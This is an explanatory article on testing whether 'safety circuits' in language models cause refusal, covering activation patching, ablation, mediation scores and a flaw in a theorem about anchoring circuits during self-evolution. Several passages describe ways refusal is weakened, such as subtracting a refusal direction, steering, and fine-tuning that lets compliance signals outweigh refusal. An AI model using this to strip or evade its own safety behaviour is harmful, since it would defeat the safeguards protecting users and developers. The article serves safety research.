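# Testing whether a safety circuit really produces refusal in a language model

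## Refusal inside a language model and the tools for intervening on it

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama refuse some requests, such as a request for instructions on making a bomb. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies which internal computations of a neural network produce a given behaviour. Researchers in this field often report that a small set of a model's components, called a "safety circuit", makes it refuse harmful requests. To test such a report, they blank out a component's output while the model is running, or replace it with the same component's output on another prompt, and check whether the model still refuses.

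### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers build a chat model in two stages. They first train a network on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting base model continues text fluently but doesn't consistently refuse requests. In the second stage, post-training, developers fine-tune the base model on examples and ratings of good replies, including refusals of harmful requests. Training produces refusals by adjusting billions of weights, without anyone writing a rule for refusing, so researchers have to work out afterwards how the network arrives at them.

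Nearly every chat model is a transformer. It represents each token of the prompt as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors up through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to, is the residual stream. This view of the architecture goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer, minus a rescaling step, as

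$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream that enters layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention output is added. The attention term is a sum over several attention heads, which move information between positions. For example, a head working at the end of the prompt can fetch information from the word "bomb" a few tokens back. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) term is a sum over neurons, which work on one position at a time. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream, called its activation, and adds its own fixed vector multiplied by that number. Since every contribution is an addition, the stream after the last layer equals the starting vector plus everything the heads and neurons added, so it makes sense to ask what one head contributed.

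After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a token, with higher logits making tokens more likely, then appends it to the text and repeats the process. A refusal therefore begins with higher logits for openings such as "Sorry" than for openings such as "Sure". Researchers often track this with the refusal logit gap, which is the score for refusal-opening tokens minus the score for compliance-opening tokens at the position just before the reply.

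The gap can also show what post-training changes. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) computed a version of it before and after every attention and MLP update, comparing harmful with harmless prompts in 18 base models and their post-trained counterparts from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The extra push towards refusal that MLPs give on harmful prompts was larger after post-training in all 18 pairs. It also moved towards the output, with the final quarter of the layers supplying a median 23% of the positive push before post-training and 64% after it. Because the method applies the model's final scoring step to intermediate vectors, it shows where refusal becomes readable as vocabulary, which may be later than where the network determines the outcome.

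### The parts of a circuit

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation. Its nodes are components or units of representation, and its edges carry information from one node to another. Some authors list only the nodes. Researchers choose what counts as a node, and published safety circuits differ a good deal in this choice.

Researchers often intervene on attention heads. Ablating a head means replacing its output with an uninformative value. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes a score that measures how much ablating a head lowers the probability of refusal, averaged over a set of harmful prompts. If ablation makes refusal more likely on a prompt, the head scores zero on that prompt, so the score does not detect heads that work against refusal. MLP neurons are a finer unit, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes its role hard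 to state.

That difficulty has led researchers to study units that don't correspond to single neurons. One is a direction, a vector in the residual stream. The usual refusal direction is the mean activation on harmful prompts minus the mean on harmless ones, and experiments in 2024 made it the best-known means of intervening on refusal. Another is the sparse feature, one unit of an auxiliary network (a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder) that researchers train to re-express a model's activations as a few active units that are easier to interpret. The auxiliary network only approximates the original, so a circuit of sparse features can miss part of what the model does. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to messages about suicidal thoughts, uses both units. It compares interventions on a refusal direction with the same interventions on random directions of equal size,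 and separately traces influences between transcoder features.

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, propose a circuit with three kinds of part, which they looked for in six chat models. They began with pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "bomb" and "model". "Harmful detection heads" are the heads whose attention from the end of the prompt shifts most towards the harmful word. "Refusal heads" are the heads whose output during the reply points most strongly along the refusal direction, and "safety neurons" are the MLP neurons that meet the same criterion. The proposed edges, which describe how the parts work together, run from detection heads through safety neurons to refusal heads.

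These selection rules all pick components by what they do while the model processes harmful prompts, so a component can pass without affecting the reply.

### Why researchers intervene

Probes have the same limitation. A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that takes the activations at some layer and predicts a label such as "harmful" or "harmless". High accuracy shows that the activations contain enough information to recover the label, but not that later layers use that information. It may be "leftover" from earlier processing, as Barez and colleagues put it.

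Weng and colleagues found that probes could already separate harmful from harmless prompts in the base models, and that post-training did not systematically improve this separation. The fact that a probe can detect harmfulness therefore cannot by itself explain the refusals that post-training adds. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests also flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sound harmful, which suggests that they respond partly to wording rather than to harmfulness alone.

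A probe that tracks harmfulness well may not be tracking refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has a harmfulness direction that cleanly separates harmful from harmless prompts but is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction (a cosine of 0.16, where 1 would mean identical directions). *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* supports the distinction with steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to push behaviour one way. Steering along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of whether the instruction was harmful.

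Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, directly measured how much the information a probe can read differs from the information the model uses, though they studied truthfulness rather than refusal. They took an established probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke it down into sparse features. Some features that weighed heavily in the probe also strongly influenced the model's own True or False answer, according to its gradients, while others mattered only to the probe. Removing sixteen of the shared features flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for sixteen probe-only features and 1% for sixteen random ones. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's own output far more than removing the shared ones did. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a result closer to refusal,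 in small models that decline factual questions. Two probes, fitted to the residual stream before and after a normalisation step, were equally accurate, but interventions showed that one had half the causal effect of the other.

### One patching run and one ablation run

The main tool is activation patching, which means running the model on one prompt while copying in chosen activations from a run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) sets out the standard procedure. The steps below apply it to refusal, using the harmful prompt "Tell me how to make a bomb" and the harmless prompt "Tell me how to make a pie".

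1. Run the model on the bomb prompt, store its activations, and note the refusal logit gap. This is the clean run, in the technical sense that it shows the behaviour under study.
2. Run the model on the pie prompt and note the gap again. This is the corrupted run, in which the behaviour is absent.
3. Run the pie prompt a second time. When the computation reaches one chosen component, say a single attention head at the last position, overwrite its output with the output stored from the bomb prompt. Let all later layers compute as usual from the altered stream.
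4. Note the gap in this patched run, and work out how much of the difference between the first two runs the patch has restored:

$$\text{restored share} = \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{pie}}}{g_{\text{bomb}} - g_{\text{pie}}}$$

In a made-up example, the gap is 8 on the bomb prompt, −6 on the pie prompt and −2.5 in the patched run, so patching the head restores 3.5 of the 14 points, or a quarter. The researcher then repeats steps 3 and 4 for every other head, layer or position of interest and averages over many pairs of prompts.

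The pair has to match because a patch can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of a model that deal with the landmark, whereas patching between English and Italian versions of one sentence locates the parts that deal with language. Matching is never perfect, however. "Bomb" and "pie" differ in harmfulness, but also because one is a weapon and the other is food, so patching with that pair alone cannot show which difference a component responds to.

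Patching can also go in the other direction, from the pie prompt into the bomb prompt, to find which patch breaks the refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions test different things. Copying from the clean run tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary for it.

The effects can be large enough to see in whole replies. Weng and colleagues gave Google's Gemma4-12B 100 harmless prompts, of which it refused 14. When they patched in the outputs of a block of attention layers from matched harmful prompts, it refused 58. When they kept the patch but restored the original outputs of certain later MLPs, refusals fell to 16, so most of the effect seems to have passed through those MLPs. The same experiment had almost no effect on Qwen3.5-9B, which refused 29 prompts before the patch, 29 after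 it, and 31 with the MLPs restored.

An ablation run is simpler. The researcher runs the bomb prompt normally and notes the gap, then runs it again with the chosen component's output set to zero or to some average value (the choice can matter a great deal). If the gap shrinks, the component was contributing to it. The researcher also ablates the same component on the pie prompt to check whether the model still answers ordinary requests. As a matched random control, the researcher ablates the same number of random components to see how much damage any removal of that size would do.

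Chu and colleagues ran such a control on their circuit. They zeroed up to 5% of attention heads, starting with the strongest detection heads, and in a separate test up to 3% of MLP neurons, starting with the strongest safety neurons. In both tests, the refusal heads' output along the refusal direction dropped steeply, while zeroing random sets of the same size barely changed it. However, this output is an internal quantity, and a model can lose some of it and still refuse.

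Ablation is also less selective than patching. A head's output on the bomb prompt may encode the request's language, grammar and topic as well as its harmfulness, and zeroing the head removes all of this information.

### An early map of refusal in Llama-2

In 2023, researchers applied this method to refusal in Llama-2-7b-chat, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, and posted the results on an online forum. They wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions, all of the form "Tell me how to make a …", and measured refusal as the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure". They then copied the residual stream from runs on harmful instructions into runs on harmless ones, one layer and one token position at a time.

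Patching produced refusal in three places, two of which were expected. Patching early layers at the object's position amounts to swapping "pie" for "bomb", and late layers at the last position carry the finished output. The unexpected place was layers 5 to 15 at a bracket in the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn, a token with no meaning of its own. Patching layer 9 there made the model decline to explain how to make a pie while still plainly talking about pie. The group took this as a sign that the model represents the task separately from whether the task is harmful.

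They next traced most of the signal to attention heads in layers 5 to 10, and six heads stood out. Patching only these six into the pie request produced a partial refusal, in which the model offered to help but warned that it could not supply a recipe with illegal ingredients. Doubling the heads' contributions produced a full refusal. The group also averaged the difference between the heads' outputs on harmful and harmless prompts into a single vector. Adding this vector to the stream made the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it suppressed refusal of harmful ones.

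The map is causal, but the group that made it called it preliminary. The prompts shared one template and one kind of harm, although four of the heads turned up again in brief trials with other templates. The six heads at natural strength produced only half a refusal, which suggests that other components normally help. Most of the evidence also shows only one direction of the effect, that activations from harmful prompts make the model refuse harmless requests. The subtraction experiment tested the other direction, but it subtracted an averaged vector from the residual stream and left the six heads in place. The group did not report removing those heads on harmful prompts.

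The experiments establish that copying the activations of six heads from a refused request into a request for pie can reproduce much of the refusal. They leave open whether Llama-2 relies on those heads when a user asks about a bomb and no activations are copied. The same question applies to every safety circuit that researchers have since proposed.

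## What it means for a circuit to be faithful

A circuit can be enough to produce a refusal without being needed for it, or the reverse. The six heads in Llama-2, for example, may be enough but not needed.

A refusal circuit is faithful if the unmodified model refuses harmful requests because of what that circuit computes. Researchers split this claim into properties that they can measure separately, but they have not always agreed on which ones. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey, found that most interpretability studies used ad hoc evaluations with no shared theory behind them, and proposed causal mediation analysis as a common basis.

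### Effects that pass through a mediator

Mediation analysis, a method from statistics, measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, used the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The total effect of the drug is the difference in recovery between treating patients and not treating them. The natural direct effect is the change in recovery if patients take the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. The natural indirect effect is the change in recovery if patients don't take the drug but take as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland had already defined the natural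 direct effect in 1992, calling it the "pure" direct effect.

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied these definitions to language models, with neurons and attention heads in the place of aspirin. In their study of gender bias, changing "The nurse said that" to "The man said that" raised the probability of "he" relative to "she" from 0.14 to 13.1, which gives the total effect. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it would have had with "man". This method is the same as activation patching. Researchers can run a model on the same text under as many interventions as they need, whereas in a medical study they can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

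For refusal, the cause is the change from a harmless prompt to a harmful one. A circuit mediates refusal if this change alters the circuit's activations and the altered activations contribute to the refusal in the unmodified model. A component with the same activation on both prompts cannot mediate refusal, even if the model would not work without it.

### The two scores

Let $m$ be a measure of refusal such as the refusal logit gap, and let $C$ be the circuit. Besides the clean run and the corrupted run, the researcher needs two mixed runs. In one, only the circuit has its clean activations and everything else has corrupted ones. In the other, only the circuit has corrupted activations. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), a study of refusal and sycophancy, turns the four measurements into two scores (each subscript names the run):

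$$F(C) = \frac{m_{\text{only } C} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

$$N(C) = \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{without } C}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The faithfulness score, $F$, is the restored share of a patching run, computed for a whole circuit. It measures sufficiency, which is how much refusal survives when only the circuit keeps its clean activations. The necessity score, $N$, measures how much refusal falls when the circuit is ablated. In the made-up example of the bomb and the pie, the gap was 8 in the clean run and −6 in the corrupted run, a difference of 14. If the gap is 5 with only the circuit clean, $F$ is (5 − (−6))/14, or about 0.79. If the gap is 1 with the circuit ablated, $N$ is (8 − 1)/14, or 0.5.

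In mediation analysis, $F$ corresponds to the ratio of the indirect effect to the total effect, and $N$ to one minus the ratio of the direct effect to the total effect. Pearl (2011), in *The Mediation Formula*, interprets the first quantity as the extent to which mediation was sufficient for the response and the second as the extent to which it was necessary. The match is exact if the researcher lets every component downstream of the circuit recompute its output. Some experiments instead hold the components outside the circuit at their stored values. The score then excludes influence that leaves the circuit and passes through an outside component, so it describes what Pearl calls a path-specific effect.

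The choice of corrupted run also matters, because it sets the zero point of $F$. For refusal, *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* uses a run on the harmful prompt with the refusal direction removed everywhere, rather than a run on a harmless prompt. Its scores therefore compare the circuit with a model that lacks that direction.

### A model with two components

A toy model shows how far the two scores can diverge. Suppose refusal depends on two components, A and B, each with activation 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones. Ablating a component sets its activation to 0, its value on harmless prompts. The circuit under test is A alone. Under each of the three rules below, refusal is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

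| Rule for refusal | Only A clean | A ablated | F | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(A, B) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| min(A, B) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7A + 0.3B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With the maximum, either component is enough to produce refusal. A researcher who only patches will conclude that A explains refusal completely, and one who only ablates will conclude that A is irrelevant. With the minimum, the model refuses only if both components are active, so each researcher reaches the other's conclusion. Pearl's 2001 paper describes a case of the minimum, in which a patient takes aspirin only when treated and the treatment works only with aspirin.

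The scores agree under the weighted sum because the contributions add up. Pearl's 2011 paper shows that this holds for linear models in general but fails once the outcome depends on a threshold. When the direct and mediated paths must both be active to cross the threshold, the necessary share exceeds the sufficient share. When either path can cross it alone, the sufficient share is larger. This matters for refusal because a reply either refuses or doesn't. Two components may add up in the logit gap but act like a maximum (either is enough) or a minimum (both are needed) when the researcher counts refusals.

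Neither score alone establishes mediation. In the earlier example of the maximum, max(A, B) equals B + A(1 − B) when activations are 0 or 1. In the second formula, A adds something only when B is inactive. On a harmful prompt B is active, so the model refuses because of B, and A is a backup component that the experiment has switched on. $F$ is 1 for A under either formula, so it cannot distinguish a component that the model uses from a backup.

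A high $N$ can also be misleading. Suppose refusal is A × D, where D has activation 1 on every prompt. Setting D to zero abolishes refusal and gives an $N$ of 1, even though D carries no information about the prompt. Replacing D's activation with its activation on the harmless prompt changes nothing, so $N$ is 0. Even with this kind of replacement, an $N$ of 1 shows only that refusal depends on the circuit. Under the minimum rule, a circuit containing only A has an $N$ of 1 but omits B, which A needs to produce refusal.

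Low scores are not conclusive either. A and B each have an $N$ of 0 under the maximum rule and an $F$ of 0 under the minimum rule, but under both rules the pair has an $N$ of 1 and an $F$ of 1.

### Scores above 1 and below 0

$F$ and $N$ can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Suppose refusal is A − 0.3B, so that B reduces it. The clean run now scores 0.7. With only A clean, refusal rises to 1, and $F$ is 1/0.7, or about 1.43. This circuit scores higher than the full model because B, which normally reduces refusal, is corrupted. With only B clean, refusal is −0.3, which is below the corrupted run, and $F$ is about −0.43. For this rule, $N$ takes the same values as $F$.

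Real circuits do score above 1 and below 0. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for circuits that determine whether a sentence should continue with an animate or an inanimate noun, and one circuit in Llama 3.2 3B scored 1.54. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores as low as −0.85 in GPT-2, from a circuit with 5% of the model's connections that was tested on the same type of sentence used to find it. A small denominator can also produce such scores. If a model barely distinguishes the harmful prompt from the harmless one, a slight change in $m$ causes a large change in $F$.

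*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* does not clip faithfulness scores above 1. This is better than rounding them down, because a score above 1 is evidence that the circuit is missing something. *MechRL* (2026) avoids such scores by comparing the model's whole next-token distribution with the circuit's and giving a score of 1 only to a perfect match. Any difference from the model lowers the score, including when the circuit refuses more readily than the model.

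### Completeness, minimality and specificity

The whole model scores 1 on both $F$ and $N$, so high scores mean little unless the circuit is small. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) therefore treats $F$ as a function of the number of connections kept, and defines circuit size as the smallest number at which $F$ reaches a chosen target.

The further criteria of completeness and minimality come from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). Their paper, *Interpretability in the Wild*, studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". The model's logit for "Mary" exceeds its logit for "John" by 3.56 on average. They identified a circuit of 26 attention heads and replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages taken over similar sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit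 retained 87% of the full model's logit difference, and they called this ratio faithfulness. Unlike $F$, it does not subtract a corrupted baseline.

They then knocked out the heads that seemed to write the answer, and the preference for the right name fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over. To catch omissions of this kind, they defined completeness. A circuit $C$ is complete if it keeps behaving like the full model $M$ when any part $K$ of the circuit is removed from both. In symbols, with $m$ now measuring performance after everything outside the named set has been knocked out, the incompleteness score

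$$|m(C \setminus K) - m(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every subset $K$ of $C$. In the toy model with the maximum rule, the circuit A fails at once: remove A from both, and the circuit has nothing left while the full model still refuses through B.

There are too many subsets of 26 heads at every position to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tested random subsets and whole classes of heads. Their circuit passed these tests, but a search that built up the worst subset one head at a time then found gaps of up to 3.09 logits, 87% of the original preference. The circuit was therefore largely sufficient but not complete, which the earlier tests had missed.

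Minimality is the opposite requirement, that the circuit contain nothing superfluous. Removing each component in turn is too crude a test, because under the maximum rule both A and B would look dispensable. Wang and colleagues' version requires that for every component $v$ in the circuit there be some set $K$ of other components whose removal makes $v$ matter:

$$|m(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - m(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large}$$

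Once B is removed, A determines whether the model refuses, so A belongs in the circuit. Every head in Wang and colleagues' circuit changed the preference by at least 1% of its original size, a lenient standard. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* later introduced statistical tests for preserved behaviour, localisation and minimality, and applied them to six published circuits. Two of these circuits could lose 20% of their edges with little effect on how well they approximated the model.

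A safety circuit is specific if intervening on it changes refusal much more than the same intervention on a matched random control does, and if the intervention leaves unrelated behaviour, such as answering harmless questions, largely intact. Ablating a component that the model needs to produce any coherent text could meet the first condition but fail the second. Punzo and colleagues' circuits met the first condition. When each circuit was just large enough to reach an $F$ of 0.85, random circuits of the same size scored 86 to 94 percentage points lower. Ablating only the 20 most important connections brought $F$ below 0.1 in all four models, and ablating other sets of 20 did not lower it comparably.

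### Causal scrubbing

A circuit can pass all these tests even if the researcher is wrong about what it computes. When a test leaves the circuit's clean activations in place, it also preserves any information in them that the explanation omits. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* set a stricter standard that tests the explanation as well as the list of components.

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by randomly replacing activations that the explanation implies are interchangeable, then measuring how much of the behaviour survives. The researcher first writes the explanation as a diagram of simple computations and assigns a part of the model to each one. Suppose that, according to the explanation, a certain head encodes only whether a request is harmful. In a run on the bomb prompt, the researcher could then replace the head's activation with its activation on any other harmful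 prompt, such as a request for help with fraud, and the model should still refuse. For components that the explanation leaves out, the replacement can come from any prompt. The researcher makes the replacements starting at the output and working back to the input.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small model that checks whether parentheses balance. An explanation of which heads matter preserved 88% of the model's performance when it also described how one set of heads works, and 84% when it described another set instead. An explanation that described both sets preserved 72%. Each added detail permits more replacements, which gives the explanation more chances to fail. This makes it hard to compare scores between explanations that differ in detail, and it favors vague ones.

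Passing the test does not prove an explanation correct either, as Redwood Research acknowledges. If every harmful prompt in the dataset mentions a weapon, the method cannot distinguish a detector of harm from a detector of weapons. It can also overrate an explanation that leaves out components that work against the behaviour. Few researchers have adopted the method. One of its creators later wrote that its main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led the group to abandon such work within months.

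### Two uses of the word "faithful"

Redwood Research uses "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation matches the "real reasons" behind a model's behaviour. Much of the later literature uses the term more narrowly. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls a circuit faithful if preserving the computation inside it is enough to recover the behaviour. *MechRL* likewise requires only that the prediction barely change when the rest of the model is patched away. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* calls a circuit faithful at an $F$ of 85%, though it also reports $N$.

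In the narrower sense, A is a perfectly faithful circuit under the maximum rule, even if the model never relies on it. From here on, we use "faithful" in the broader sense, to mean that the circuit accounts for the model's own refusal. We call a circuit "sufficient" if a high $F$ is the only evidence for it, but we keep the established name for $F$, the faithfulness score.

### What can pass for faithfulness

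An explanation of a circuit can easily seem faithful just because it is plausible. Induction heads, for example, are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, so that after "A B … A" they predict "B". In the usual account, one head marks each token with the token before it, so that a later head can find the earlier "A" and copy what followed. When Redwood Research scrubbed a small model according to this account, only 35% of the performance remained. The figure rose to 86% after they added several more routes for information to the account, including matches on three consecutive tokens. An account in which one head detects harm and another writes the refusal is just as easy to believe, but its plausibility is no evidence about the routes it leaves out.

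Stability across samples can also give false confidence. Punzo and colleagues repeated their search on three samples of sentences and found nearly the same circuits, with an overlap between 0.8 and 1 (where 1 means identical). That rules out an accident of sampling, but any fixed selection rule can be wrong in the same way on every sample. For example, a component might be active on every harmful prompt even though no later component reads its output. A ranking by activity would place it at the top in every sample, yet its $F$ and $N$ would both be 0. Punzo and colleagues also ran ablations, but they still describe their circuits as neither complete nor unique.

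The most consequential mistake is to confuse mediation with control. The toy model can be given another component E, so that refusal is max(A, B, E), with E equal to 0 on every prompt, harmful or harmless. Setting E to 1 makes the model refuse a request for pie. E therefore controls refusal but does not mediate it, because E plays no part when the unmodified model refuses. Both its scores are 0 because its clean and corrupted activations are the same. Pearl similarly distinguishes natural effects, in which patients take the aspirin they would have taken anyway, from controlled effects, in which the experimenter sets the dose.

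Steering is a controlled intervention because the researcher chooses the vector and its strength. Doubling the six heads' contributions in Llama-2 was also a controlled intervention, and it caused a full refusal only at a strength beyond what the harmful prompts had produced. If such an intervention causes refusal, it shows that later layers respond to the activation, but not whether harmful prompts normally produce that activation at that strength.

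The same formula can serve either purpose. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) examines how a steering vector for refusal works in three chat models. Its faithfulness score has the same form as $F$, but 0 stands for the unsteered model and 1 for the fully steered one. A circuit that scores close to 1 transmits the steering vector's effect to the reply. The model may use other components when it refuses a harmful request without steering, and this score would not reveal them.

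## Why faithfulness has to be measured and cannot simply be assumed in a proof

If a circuit really accounts for a model's refusals, developers could hold the circuit's activations in place while training the model further, for example to make it better at mathematics, and expect it to go on refusing. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) proposes a method of this kind, along with a theorem that limits how much refusal can change. The theorem holds only if the circuit is faithful, which one line of its proof assumes.

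### A theorem about anchored circuits

The method is meant for self-evolution, in which a model trains on problems and answers it generates itself. Liu and colleagues ran two self-evolution algorithms for 500 steps on small chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The models became better at reasoning but refused fewer harmful requests. Under one algorithm, the refusal rate fell from 99.0% to 69.9% for Qwen, from 98.7% to 75.4% for Gemma and from 96.2% to 72.1% for Llama.

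To prevent this, the researchers first identify a safety circuit in the original model. They use transcoders to express the model's activations as sparse features, and give each feature $f$ an attribution score:

$$\alpha_f = \frac{\partial \log \pi(\text{refuse} \mid x)}{\partial f} \times f$$

Here $\pi(\text{refuse} \mid x)$ is the probability that the model refuses prompt $x$. The derivative measures how sensitive refusal is to a small change in the feature, and the score is this derivative times the feature's activation. The circuit consists of every feature whose average score on harmful prompts reaches a chosen threshold. In these models, 1.2% to 1.8% of all features met the threshold.

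During further training, the researchers add a penalty called the anchor loss. It grows as the circuit's activations on a set of reference prompts move away from their original values. Features outside the circuit can change freely. According to the theorem, if the anchor loss after training is at most $\epsilon$, then the average refusal probability on harmful prompts has changed by at most

$$C\sqrt{\epsilon}$$

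where $C$ is a constant that depends on the size of the circuit, among other things. If the anchor loss is zero, refusal cannot have changed at all.

### The step that assumes faithfulness

The proof begins with Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total variation distance between two probability distributions by the square root of half their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The anchor loss is a KL divergence, so a loss of at most $\epsilon$ keeps the distributions of circuit activations before and after training within $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$ of each other in total variation distance.

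Next, Liu and colleagues write the refusal probability in terms of the circuit's activations, $f_S$:

$$\pi(\text{refuse} \mid x) \approx g(f_S(x))$$

for some function $g$. They infer that a small change in the circuit's activations can cause only a small change in refusal, at most $L_g$ times as large. Combining this with the result from Pinsker's inequality gives the theorem, with $C = L_g B\sqrt{|S|/2}$, where $|S|$ is the number of features in the circuit and $B$ is the largest activation a feature can have.

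The approximation in the middle is the faithfulness claim. It assumes that refusal depends only on the circuit's activations, so nothing outside the circuit can affect refusal without changing those activations. The proof bases this on the high attribution scores of the circuit's features and on a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast one quantity can change with another. But the condition the theorem assumes limits how fast the circuit's activations change with the model's weights. The proof needs a limit on how fast refusal changes with the circuit's activations, and it needs refusal not to change for any other reason.

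Liu and colleagues also point out that the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, is Lipschitz. However, components outside the circuit contribute to those logits too.

*BlockCert* (2025) replaces the blocks of a transformer with approximations and uses a Lipschitz argument to bound the resulting error. It bounds the error of each replacement and how much each block can amplify an error in its input, so the error of the whole model is at most a weighted sum of the blocks' errors. The argument works because the blocks make up the whole model, so no other part can change the output.

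Two other gaps in the proof are easier to repair. Pinsker's inequality compares distributions of activations over many prompts, which would stay the same if training swapped the activations of two prompts, even if refusal reversed on both. Comparing activations prompt by prompt, as the training penalty does, avoids this. The theorem also concerns harmful prompts, but the anchor loss is computed on reference prompts, so the two sets have to come from the same population. Whether refusal depends on anything outside the circuit is a fact about the particular model, so better mathematics cannot repair the faithfulness step.

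### A counterexample

Suppose the refusal probability is sigmoid(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the circuit's contribution and *b* is the contribution of everything else. The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5. In the original model, *a* and *b* both equal 1, so the refusal probability is sigmoid(2), or 0.88. Training leaves *a* at 1 but moves *b* to −3, which lowers the probability to sigmoid(−2), or 0.12. The anchor loss is zero because *a* has not moved, so the theorem implies that the refusal probability cannot change, yet the model has gone from usually refusing to usually complying.

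In the original model, *a* and *b* have the same attribution score, so the selection rule would have put both in the circuit or neither. We can separate them by starting *a* at 2 and *b* at 0. Refusal still has a probability of 0.88, but the score of *b* is now zero, because the score multiplies sensitivity by activation. The rule selects only *a*, and moving *b* to −4 does the same damage as before. The rule also excludes any feature that pushes towards compliance, since its score is negative, so training can strengthen such features without penalty.

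Something similar can happen in real models. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied chat models that refused less after brief fine-tuning on harmless examples. The study applied each model's final scoring step to the residual stream after every layer, to compare the scores of tokens that typically begin a refusal with those of tokens that begin a compliant answer. After fine-tuning, the refusal scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance scores rose earlier and ended higher. These models had no anchor, so the study does not test the theorem directly, but it suggests that a refusal signal can remain after fine-tuning and still be outweighed by a competing signal.

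Guo and colleagues also copied the residual stream after the final layer from the original model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original margin between refusal and compliance. They conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change. But the model computes its next-token scores from this final residual stream alone, so copying it was almost bound to restore the margin, wherever in the network the change arose.

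A circuit can fail in another way, even if it contains everything that matters. Suppose refusal is sigmoid(*wa*), where *w* is a weight in a later layer that multiplies *a*. If *a* stays at 1, changing *w* from 2 to −2 lowers refusal from 0.88 to 0.12, and the anchor loss is again zero. The proof therefore requires the function *g* to be the same before and after training.

Stating the missing assumption repairs the theorem. Suppose that, in both the original and the trained model, the refusal probability is always within $\delta$ of $g(f_S)$, with the same $g$ (and suppose that $g$ meets the Lipschitz condition). The change in refusal is then at most

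$$C\sqrt{\epsilon} + 2\delta$$

In the first counterexample, $g$ has to give a single answer for *a* = 1, although the true probability is 0.88 before training and 0.12 after. The best answer is 0.5, which is off by 0.38 both before and after training. The term $2\delta$ is then 0.76, exactly the change that the original theorem ruled out. The repaired theorem is correct, but it is only as useful as the estimate of $\delta$, which has to cover the trained model as well as the original.

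Liu and colleagues do consider that they may have identified the wrong circuit. Another theorem compares the identified circuit with their "true safety circuit" and adds a term for the difference. Its proof bounds the effect of missed features using their attribution scores, but those scores describe the original model. In the adjusted counterexample, *b* caused the entire change even though its score was zero.

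The phrase "true circuit" also appears in another theorem, about how many prompts are enough to identify the circuit. There, it means the set of features that would pass the threshold if the scores had no sampling error. Using more prompts makes the scores more precise, but precise scores don't prove that refusal depends on those features alone.

### Empirical facts as premises

In a remark after the main theorem, Liu and colleagues describe faithfulness as "not a theoretical premise, but an empirical property" that their intervention experiments verify. It is empirical, but it is also a premise. An engineer who calculates how much weight a bridge can carry relies on a laboratory measurement of the steel's strength, and if that measurement is wrong, so is the calculation.

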